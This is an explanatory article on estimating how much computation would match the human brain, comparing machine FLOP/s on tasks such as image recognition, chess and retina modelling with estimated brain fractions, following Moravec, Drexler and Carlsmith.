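# The Computing Cost of Human-Level Tasks: Comparisons of AI with Human Cognition as Evidence About AI Progress

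## What is compared when a machine's computing cost is set against a brain's

Researchers compare the computation used by artificial intelligence with that of the human brain to estimate how much hardware software as capable as a person would need. Their evidence comes from tasks that computers already do about as well as people, such as naming the object in a photograph or transcribing speech. Engineers can measure how much computation such a task takes. If researchers can also estimate how much of the brain does the equivalent work, they can use the two figures to estimate the computing capacity that would match a whole brain.

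That capacity matters for the pace of AI because software costs almost nothing to copy, but someone has to buy the hardware to run each copy. If the first program with a person's full range of skills needed a building full of equipment, there would be only a handful of copies, and their number would grow only as fast as manufacturers could build more machines. If the same program ran on a machine that a small laboratory can afford, thousands of copies could be at work soon after the first. When the roboticist Moravec (1998) wrote *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and fell short of the power he thought it would take to match human behaviour. He saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to create one artificial person when millions of inexpensive real people were available.

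### Computation, skill and speed

The usual unit in these comparisons is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A job requires a certain number of FLOP, and a machine's capacity is the number it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time the job takes.

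One PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a machine of this capacity as its standard of comparison. NVIDIA released a machine with almost exactly that capacity in 2017 for $150,000. A high-end gaming processor from the same year had a capacity of about 0.01 PFLOP/s, and the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight had about 100 PFLOP/s.

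FLOP/s is an incomplete measure of a computer. A machine also needs enough memory to hold its data and fast enough links to move the data around, or its arithmetic units sit idle. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith therefore assumes in his estimates that memory and communication are adequate, and warns against using a FLOP/s figure alone to judge which actual computers could do a brain's work.

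A system's competence is the range and quality of what it can do. This is separate from its throughput, which is how much of a task it completes per unit of time, such as images per second or sentences per minute. Carlsmith's examples of human tasks specify both. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and produce working code within an hour. Another is to take at most a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*, and to do it as well as an average reviewer would. A program that took a year to write an equally good review would have the competence but not the throughput, and would be of little use for most purposes. Carlsmith considers only inputs and outputs, not whether a machine is conscious or works the way a brain does.

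For a fair comparison with a brain, the machine's computation has to be scaled to human speed by multiplying the FLOP the program uses per item by the number of items a person handles per second.

All this concerns running a system, which is the computation it uses each time it does a task. Training, the computation that creates the system, is much larger. Carlsmith cites the image-recognition network ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a 1 PFLOP/s machine in full use, the training would take a little under three hours and each picture a hundred-thousandth of a second. Developers need to train a system only once, however many copies they run. In 1998, Moravec described how big computers at the factory would work through the training examples, and the manufacturer would copy the results into large numbers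 of robots with modest processors. People, however, each have to learn separately. Drexler therefore leaves the forming of long-term memories out of the brain's side of his comparison and compares only performing a task with running a program.

### From one task to a whole brain

The brain contains about 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Carlsmith estimates that it has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which these signals pass. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that the popular figure of 86 billion neurons is based on four brains. With five more from a second study, the data are compatible with averages from 61 to 99 billion, so 10^11 is accurate enough for estimates that aim only at the right power of ten. The brain runs on about 20 watts, as Wang (2026) notes in *How does the brain do more with less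 energy?*, and a computer that matches its capacity may use far more.

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power in FLOP/s in two main ways. In the mechanistic method, they count neurons, synapses and signals and assign a number of operations to each, so the answer depends heavily on how much of the cell's chemistry they think is relevant. In the functional method, they find a machine that already does the work of one part of the brain, or performs one of its functions, and scale up its FLOP/s to the whole brain, without assuming anything about how neurons compute.

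Drexler's version of the functional method is a ratio of two fractions:

**R = brain fraction / machine fraction**

The machine fraction is the share of a 1 PFLOP/s machine's capacity that a task uses when run at human speed. The brain fraction is the share of the brain's current activity that an equivalent task would account for. Drexler calls this the "task-INA fraction", where INA stands for immediate neural activity. The capacity ratio, R, is the machine's capacity divided by the brain's, so an R above 1 means the machine has more capacity.

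The formula follows from proportion. Suppose a task requires *c* FLOP/s at human speed and the equivalent work occupies a fraction *b* of the brain. If equal shares of brain activity always correspond to equal amounts of computation, the whole brain's capacity is *c/b*. The reference machine has 10^15 FLOP/s, so its capacity is 10^15/(*c/b*) times the brain's. This equals *b*/(*c*/10^15), the fraction of the brain used divided by the fraction of the machine used.

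In an invented example, a program reads handwritten addresses as accurately as a postal clerk and uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP on each. The clerk reads one address every two seconds, so the program needs 10^12 FLOP/s to keep pace. That is a thousandth of a PFLOP/s, which makes the machine fraction 0.1%. If turning ink marks into an address occupies 1% of the clerk's brain activity, R is 1% divided by 0.1%, or 10, and the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 FLOP/s.

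R differs from the machine's speed advantage. A 1 PFLOP/s machine could read 500 addresses in a second, a thousand times the clerk's rate. But the machine would be using all its capacity and the clerk only a hundredth, so the capacity ratio is 10, not 1,000.

The 1% is the weak point of this comparison. Nobody can measure it, partly because no brain does exactly what the program does. While reading the address, the clerk may also notice a stain on the envelope and remember having once lived on that street, but only the activity equivalent to the program's output belongs in the brain fraction. Any error in this fraction directly affects R, as repeating the example with other guesses shows.

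| Assumed brain fraction | Implied capacity of the whole brain | R |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 |
| 1% | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10^16 FLOP/s | 0.1 |

If the guess for the brain fraction is ten times too high, R is ten times too high. The break-even point does not depend on the guess, because R equals 1 when the brain fraction equals the machine fraction, here 0.1%. Someone who distrusts the figure of 1% can therefore ask the easier question of whether reading an address could plausibly take up less than a thousandth of the clerk's brain activity. Drexler similarly combines the doubts about a comparison into one number and invites readers to choose their own range for it, for reasons that are clearest in the case of vision.

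### Enough, and the least that would do

An estimate of this kind is evidence that some amount of computation is enough, but not that so much is necessary. Carlsmith explains the difference by imagining someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. The only known bridge of this sort is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, the builder may become confident that 100,000 are enough. The minimum could be lower, but the builder doesn't know by how much, because they have studied only one bridge, not the limits of bridge-building.

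In the same way, if the clerk's brain comes out at 10^14 FLOP/s, that capacity should be enough for everything the clerk can do, provided someone can write software for the clerk's other abilities that is as efficient as the address reader. Better software might need only a tenth as much. The first software that works might also need much more, since an estimate of what could be enough does not predict what engineers will find first. Carlsmith distinguishes the computation that suffices in principle from the computation required by systems that people could actually find and train.

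Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that at least a few tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain does them about as efficiently as possible. If he is right, an estimate of the computing power sufficient to match the brain would also be close to the minimum needed for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the suggestion.

For similar reasons, Carlsmith is wary of talk about "the FLOP/s equivalent" of a brain. Asking for that number is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no answer until somebody says what the bricks are supposed to do.

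### The argument in steps

People have used comparisons with the brain to predict AI progress for decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute one form of the argument to Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. In this argument, processing power beyond the brain's will be inexpensive within several decades, people will probably then develop human-level software within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Drexler concludes more narrowly that "substantially superhuman computational capacity" will already exist when broadly capable software arrives, and he does not predict when that will be.

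Joined to what other writers have said about the consequences, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computers do a number of narrow tasks about as well as people, and engineers know how much computation each one takes at human speed.
2. For each task it is possible to set limits on the share of a brain's activity that does the equivalent work, even though nobody can measure that share exactly.
3. In tasks as unlike one another as recognising images, transcribing speech and translating, the brain fraction is larger than the machine fraction. A 1 PFLOP/s machine therefore has at least the capacity of a brain.
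4. Machines of that capacity are cheap.
5. Once software with a person's full range of competence exists, and if it is about as efficient as the software for the narrow tasks, it will run on cheap machines at human speed or faster.
6. The owners of such software can copy it onto every suitable machine they can get, so that one working system soon becomes a great many.
7. A great many fast systems would do an enormous amount of work, some of it research on AI itself. Capability would then advance rapidly and spread widely.

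The argument is about what would happen once the software existed, and it includes no prediction that the software will exist by a given time. The strength of its last step depends on what besides computation limits progress.

Copying on that scale requires a hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. If the hardware's owners use it for AI, many other powerful systems will follow the first almost immediately. If the software is instead developed while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems will stay rare for some time.

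"Overhang" is also used in other ways. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes new algorithms that exploit existing computers far better than the old ones did. *Taboo “compute overhang”* gives as one sense the gap between the first human-level AI and a better design that used the same amount of training computation. "Hardware overhang" here always has AI Impacts' meaning.

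With the figures from the address reader, Sunway TaihuLight, at 10^17 FLOP/s, could run a thousand human-speed copies of a program that needed 10^14 FLOP/s, but only one of a program that needed 10^17.

Which of these situations occurs depends on whether hardware or software is the last requirement to be met. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, an account of a talk he gave with Shulman, considers both cases. If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for a second. The number of copies can then grow only as hardware does. If an insight about software is missing instead, computers will keep improving while researchers look for it, well past the point of matching a brain's computing power. Whoever finds the insight will have the hardware to run many copies immediately, or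 fewer copies that are faster or larger.

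## The retina and robot vision

The retina is a paper-thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The lens projects an image onto it, and about 100 million light-sensitive cells, the photoreceptors, turn the image into electrical signals. Bipolar cells carry these signals to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal and amacrine cells connect sideways, so light falling on one spot affects the signals from the spots around it.

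In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and computers already did similar work. The retina lies at the edge of the nervous system, where researchers can study it even in living animals. Its job is also simple by the brain's standards. In Moravec's description, each ganglion cell covers one patch of the image and signals differences in brightness, either across the patch (an edge) or from one moment to the next (motion). Programs that steer robots by camera must also detect edges and motion. From his experience with such programs, Moravec estimated that one detection takes about 100 computer instructions.

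He took the retina to handle about ten images per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. The work of the whole retina is then

10^6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 detections per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by 10^5 gives 10^14 for the whole brain, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. If one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, the retina's work takes a millionth of the capacity of a 1 PFLOP/s machine. The retina is a hundred-thousandth the size of the brain, so the capacity ratio R is 10.

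Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 10^11 neurons gives 1,000 per neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each neuron.

### The check against chess

Moravec tested the result on chess, a very different skill from vision. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using specialised chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of 10^14. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make him and the machine about equal, as they were in the match. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) adds that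 hardly anyone else could apply their brainpower to chess that efficiently.

The agreement is weak evidence because Moravec's figure of one thirtieth was a guess that nobody had checked by measurement. A guess of one three-hundredth would have implied 10^15 for the brain from the same chess match, and a guess of one third would have implied 10^13. The estimate also depends on the program. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of move sequences, and a program that reached the same strength by searching fewer sequences would have lowered the estimate.

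### What else the retina computes

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. In *The Standard Model of the Retina*, Meister (2025) counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each at the end of its own circuit. Some fire when an object moves in one direction but not the opposite one. Others fire when an object moves differently from its background, but not when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye turns. Some respond more to an approaching surface than to a receding one. Some fire near the leading edge of a moving object, even though the photoreceptors are slow enough that the response should lag behind it.

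A longer list of functions need not require much more computation, however. Meister argues that one fairly simple model accounts for nearly all of them. In this model, each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light that has recently fallen on a small area and passes on the result only if the sum exceeds a threshold. The ganglion cell then adds up what it receives from many bipolar cells. If a pattern of fine stripes flips, so that light and dark change places, the total light stays the same, and a cell that only added up the light would not respond. But some bipolar cells now receive more light and others less. Since only the increases pass the threshold, the ganglion cell fires. With other weights, and with inhibition from amacrine cells, the same arithmetic detects the direction of motion, an approaching object or texture.

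Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, are less satisfied with current knowledge. Two stages of this kind predict responses to still photographs well, but natural moving scenes seem to need at least three. Deep neural networks have so far been the most successful models of responses to moving scenes, and they require far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors.

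### The cost of predicting ganglion cells

Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to run two such networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) recorded ganglion cells in isolated salamander retinas while showing them natural images, and trained a three-layer network to predict the firing. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was above 0.7. The practical ceiling was about 0.8, because a cell's response varies slightly when the same images are repeated. Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information forward from each moment to the next, on cells from primate retinas. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

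The Stanford neurobiologist Stephen Baccus, a co-author of the salamander study, gave the dimensions of its network in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The input is a patch of 50 × 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. The first layer applies eight filters at each of 36 × 36 positions, and every filter covers 15 × 15 pixels and all 40 time steps. Applying a filter once takes 18,000 FLOP, with one multiplication and one addition per value. The layer does this 10,368 times, which takes 1.87 × 10^8 FLOP. The second layer adds about 10^7 FLOP, and the last layer, which turns the results into a prediction for one cell, adds about 10^4. Running the network at 100 time steps per second therefore takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

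Predicting a second cell's response requires only another copy of the small last layer. Baccus could easily imagine 2,500 cells sharing one network, which would reduce the computation to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. If only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment shared it, the figure would be around 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, so the estimate for a whole retina depends heavily on how many cells share a network. Work on mice suggests that sharing on this scale is realistic. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a network with a common core and a small readout for each recorded unit, tested on 17,272 units from ten recording sessions. The units were terminals of ganglion-cell fibres, and several may belong to the same cell.

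Batty's network uses about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not know how the computation would grow with the number of cells, so he attributed all of it to a single cell. For a million ganglion cells, the estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s based on the salamander network and 10^14 based on Batty's, compared with Moravec's 10^9.

Part of this gap comes from how often each cell is updated. Moravec's estimate assumes 10 updates per second, while the salamander network makes 100 and Batty's makes about 1,200. Moravec's rate may be too low, since people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. Faster updating accounts for a factor of only 10 for the salamander network and 120 for Batty's. The rest comes from the work done at each update, which is 100 instructions in Moravec's estimate and around 100,000 FLOP in both networks.

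### Why the networks may cost more than the job

Unlike a program that finds edges, a network that predicts a cell's firing has to reproduce the cell's quirks of timing and strength, whether or not the rest of the brain uses them. It may also reproduce them in a roundabout way, as in a case Virgili and Marre recount. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire when the next flash should have come. A deep network trained on retinal recordings reproduced this response, and its makers inferred from its inner workings that the response might arise where bipolar cells of different speeds converge. But later experiments traced the correct timing to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. The network had predicted the response without using the retina's mechanism, so its size is little evidence of how much computation that mechanism takes.

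Carlsmith treats the high figures as weak evidence for several reasons. He was unsure how much of a network a million cells could share or how large a patch of image each would need, and he was wary of relying on a few studies he had not examined in depth. The researchers had chosen the sizes of their networks without showing that smaller ones would fail. He also found it surprising that the functions missing from Moravec's list should multiply the computation required by 10,000 or 100,000, if Moravec was right about edges and motion. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist he consulted, expected the robot-vision figures to be accurate. Networks that name the object in a photograph take in about twenty times as many pixels as the salamander network, yet use a similar 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. They probably do some of the retina's work, along with much that the retina does not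 do.

Baccus also expected a fairly small network to be enough. He thought his own network could probably be simpler if it directly included some of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms.

The networks could also be too small. The salamander model received only small black-and-white patches as input. Baccus's laboratory had barely tested it with dim light or sudden changes in brightness, and had not checked whether it reproduces the way neighbouring cells fire together, which most researchers think carries information. An average score can also hide a serious failure. In Baccus's example, a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes might have only a slightly lower correlation.

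An artificial retina that restored sight would show how much computation is enough to do the retina's job. After 30 years of work, people with retinal implants still could not read. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister, who wrote the 2025 review, attributes this to the connection between the implant and the optic nerve. The electrodes stimulate many fibres at once, and surgeons cannot know beforehand which ones. He says researchers in the field generally agree that a computer with a separate connection to each fibre could supply signals that would let the brain see.

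### Smaller models from 2026

Two studies of marmoset monkeys, both from April 2026, use models small enough to narrow the range. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) predict each cell's response from 15 × 15 pixels over the last 30 frames, at 85 frames per second. Their model keeps space and time separate, so a computer can reduce each new frame to two numbers, one for the centre of the cell's field of view and one for its surroundings, and then combine the last 30 values of each. These dimensions imply about 1,000 FLOP per frame, or roughly 10^5 FLOP/s per cell and 10^11 FLOP/s for a million cells.

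A model this simple adds up light and dark, so it misses fine patterns in which the two cancel out. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of the contrast within the cell's field of view. With natural movies, this improved the correlation between predicted and actual responses by 5 or 6% for parasol cells, a well-known type with large fields, and by 32% for a mixed group of still larger cells. It made no difference for the small midget cells.

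With this addition, the computer has to filter every pixel over time before it measures the contrast, so it can no longer start by reducing each frame to two numbers. With the same 15 × 15 pixels and 30 frames, the required computation rises to about 10^6 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^12 for the retina, unless neighbouring cells share the filtering.

Sridhar and colleagues also compared their model with a more elaborate one that divides each cell's receptive field into subunits, much as bipolar cells do. On flickering checkerboards, the simpler model predicted most cells' responses better. That may be because the elaborate model has more parameters to fit from limited recordings, and it might do as well if given more data. They did not run the comparison on natural movies or test a deep network, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy is lost by using a small model.

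Counting connections gives a similar figure. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who assumed one multiplication for each of the retina's billion or so synapses, 12 times per second, and arrived at a minimum of about 10^10 FLOP/s. A requirement between 10^10 and 10^12 FLOP/s therefore looks more likely for the retina than Moravec's 10^9, which leaves out too much, or the networks' 10^13 to 10^14, which comes from systems that were not designed to minimize computation.

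### From the retina to the brain

The multiplier from retina to brain is as uncertain as the estimate of the retina's own computation. Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, so its volume is 0.4 cubic centimetres and the brain is only about 4,000 times as large. By neuron count, the ratio of brain to retina is 1,000 if photoreceptors are included and nearer 10,000 if they are not. By synapse count, it is at least 100,000.

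The table applies each ratio to each estimate of the retina's computation. The ratios and the results for Moravec and the two networks are Carlsmith's. The column for the small models repeats his calculation with 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Moravec | Small models | Salamander network | Batty's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 to 10^17 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
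| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^14 to 10^16 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^16 to 10^18 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Moravec's figure for the retina implies between 10^12 and 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and the two networks imply between 10^16 and 10^20. A 1 PFLOP/s machine would at least equal the brain under the first range but have at most a tenth of its capacity under the second. The small models give results on both sides of parity, with R between 0.001 and 10. Much of that spread comes from the choice of multiplier, which cannot be settled by modeling the retina better.

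Moravec defended scaling by volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. He argued that smaller neurons could have evolved elsewhere in the brain with the same energy and material, so counting neurons would be misleading. Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain have different structures and work under different constraints, and preferred to count neurons. Meister favoured an estimate based on synapses and the rate at which signals reach them, although he had not done the calculation. Synapses are the natural unit if most of the brain's computation takes place there, and they give the largest multiplier.

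All these methods assume that a unit of brain does about as much computing as a unit of retina, but there are reasons to doubt this. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can have tens of thousands of inputs, many more than a typical neuron in the retina. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely one way, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. Baccus thought this feedback might make timing important to within a millisecond, which models that average over 10 milliseconds would miss. The retina also probably changes less with experience, so a model of it can leave out most of the computing the brain does to learn.

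But the retina could equally need more computation for its size than the rest of the brain. Moravec argued that vision matters so much to survival that evolution had probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Drexler likewise assumes that an active retina has more activity per unit volume than the brain as a whole. When Open Philanthropy asked Baccus whether neurons in the cortex would take as much computation to model as those in the retina, he answered "maybe". Meister did not see the retina as particularly simple, since it has about a hundred cell types and intricate wiring, and he was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit for the brain. He pointed out that the brain uses large numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single quantity, and that a computer would not need the duplicates because its parts are reliable.

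## Image recognition and the visual cortex

Estimates based on the retina depend on how much computing the rest of the brain does compared with the retina, which nobody knows. Drexler instead starts from tasks that the brain itself performs, such as recognising objects. People do this largely with the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Since about 2015, image-recognition networks have named the objects in photographs about as accurately as people do.

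### Two black boxes

Drexler assumes nothing about how the brain or the software works inside. Assigning a number of FLOP to each synaptic signal requires equating the release of a chemical between two cells with arithmetic on a chip. Drexler avoids this by using two fractions, one comparing machines with machines and the other comparing brains with brains.

This also reduces a weakness of FLOP/s as a measure, which is that it ignores how much slow memory limits real programs. If memory slows an image network about as much as other software on the same machine, the effect roughly cancels, but it would not if a program with a person's full abilities needed far more memory per operation than an image network does.

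Drexler's informal measure for the brain is immediate neural activity, which means the activity at a given moment that could serve some task, considered as information processing. In a person walking down a street, it includes seeing, hearing, keeping balance and thinking about lunch. It excludes forming long-term memories because a trained image network, unlike neurons in the visual cortex, does not learn while it runs.

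Drexler's estimate of the brain fraction starts from the volume of the relevant cortex. He considers this cautious because activity rises in the regions a task requires, which is why brain scans are informative. An area that fills a tenth of the brain may account for more than a tenth of the brain's activity while a person is looking for something.

### The Inception comparison

Drexler's example is Inception, a family of Google networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. He estimates that they need about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second, a rate close to that of human vision. The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain, and he supposes that the equivalent work would need about 1% of the brain.

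Machine fraction = 10^10 / 10^15 = 10^-5

Brain fraction = 10% × 1% = 10^-3

R = 10^-3 / 10^-5 = 100

The machine figure is rounded down. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed most of their networks to use 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. Each multiply-add is two operations, so this is 3 × 10^9 FLOP per image, or 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. With the unrounded figure, R is 33.

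The required accuracy makes a much larger difference. In ImageNet, the annual contest for which the team built Inception, a program offers five labels for each photograph and makes an error if none is correct. A single Inception network that processed each image once had an error rate of 10.07%. The team won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.67% by averaging the results of seven networks, each of which processed 144 different crops of each image. That took 1,008 times as much computation, enough to push R well below 1.

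More efficient designs soon removed the need for this extra computation. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) achieved an error rate of 5.6% with a single network processing each image once, using 5 billion multiply-adds. By Carlsmith's count, the later EfficientNet-B2 reaches an error rate of about 5% with 10^9 FLOP. The table keeps Drexler's brain fraction of 10^-3 and changes only the network.

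| Network | Error rate | FLOP per image | Machine fraction at 10 images per second | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (2014), one network, one look | 10.07% | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^-5 | 33 |
| Inception (2014), contest entry | 6.67% | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^-2 | 0.03 |
| Inception (2015) | 5.6% | 10^10 | 10^-4 | 10 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | about 5% | 10^9 | 10^-5 | 100 |

An R of 100 is therefore a reasonable figure for human-level scores on this test, although the 2014 network did not reach those scores at that value of R.

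Visual cortex occupies about a fifth of the brain by Drexler's higher estimate, and much of it extracts features as image networks do. He thinks it would be hard to argue that this early processing takes more than 0.1 or less than 0.001 of the brain's activity. With a machine fraction of 10^-5, those limits put R between 100 and 10,000. His example uses the lower limit, 10^-3, which gives an R of 100.

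R falls to 1 only if the equivalent work takes 10^-5 of the brain. By neuron count, that is about a million cells, as many as there are fibres in one optic nerve. That seems too few to recognise what is in a scene ten times a second. But the fraction at which R equals 1 is larger for networks that use more computation. For the 2014 contest entry it is 3% of the brain, and few people would be confident that naming objects takes more than that.

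### Where the human score came from

The usually cited human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with 13 sample pictures of every category for reference. The 2014 Inception entry had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12%, and nearly half of these errors came from overlooking the correct category in the list. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes the first network to beat the 5.1% rate, with an error rate of 4.94%, and warns that this does not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

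The contest partly measured memory for dog breeds. It included more than 120 kinds of dog, and over a third of the first annotator's mistakes were confusions between similar animals. Another quarter came from not knowing that a category existed. The network made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it more often missed small or thin objects, and it had trouble with colour filters, sketches and plush toys.

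The annotators also took about a minute per image. The accuracy figure in the comparison therefore comes from people slowly searching through a list, while the rate of ten images per second comes from experiments on recognition at a glance. At one image per minute, EfficientNet-B2 would need less than 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and R would be about 60,000 even if the annotator used only 0.1% of the brain.

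Such a ratio is weak evidence of the brain's capacity, because evolution did not prepare brains to search lists of dog breeds or to multiply. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in the head takes a great deal of neural activity, but a computer does it in a single FLOP. Spotting food and predators is a better test of what neurons can do, so the right comparison is with recognition at a glance. Carlsmith cites a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. On ordinary images the networks were more accurate by over 5%, while people generally did better on altered ones.

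### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith repeats the calculation with wider ranges and adds a correction for the ways networks fall short of human vision. He starts with EfficientNet-B2 running at ten images per second, which takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. A 1995 estimate put the number of neurons in human V1 at about 3 × 10^8, but more recent counts in chimpanzees suggest that the human number could be nearly ten times as high. He therefore estimates that V1 contains between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons, and the visual cortex as a whole between 1% and 10%.

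He then has to guess how much of this tissue's processing capacity goes to anything like image classification. His guesses range from 1% of V1 to 10% of the whole visual cortex, with a middle guess of 1% of the whole visual cortex.

Finally, Carlsmith multiplies the network's computation by 10, 100 or 1,000. The factor of 10 roughly covers the difference in resolution, since a typical network takes in 150,000 values and the retina has about a million output cells. The factor of 100 is based on BiT-L, a network that uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and does better on unfamiliar photographs. The performance of earlier systems had dropped by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a collection of such photographs, while BiT-L included the correct label among its first five guesses 80% of the time. The factor of 1,000 allows for another tenfold improvement, a number he says he "pulled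 out of thin air".

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex doing equivalent work | Brain fraction | Increase in computation | Whole brain, FLOP/s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10 to 100 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 0.1 to 1 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.003 to 0.03 |

The middle row assumes the same 1% of visual cortex as Drexler does, but its R is 100 to 1,000 times lower. The larger network accounts for a factor of 100, and a smaller estimate of the visual cortex accounts for up to another factor of 10. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how good the network has to be for the comparison to be fair.

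There are two consistent ways to compare a network with the brain when the network performs worse than a person. Drexler estimates how much neural tissue would match the network's actual performance, so a weaker network corresponds to a smaller fraction of the brain. Carlsmith estimates how much computation a network would need to perform as well as a person, and compares that with everything the brain devotes to the task. Reducing the brain fraction because the network is weak and also scaling up the network would count the same shortcoming twice. Both Drexler and Carlsmith use 1% of the brain, but Drexler's fraction should be smaller because it covers a less demanding task, which suggests that at least one of the figures is wrong.

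Carlsmith gives these results little weight, taking them mainly as weak evidence that his range from the mechanistic method, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, is not far too low. An estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only a thousandth of the computation needed to cover 1% of V1. He also notes that other visual tasks take more computation. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and outlines several objects in an image, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. At ten images per second, the break-even brain fraction for that task is 0.3%.

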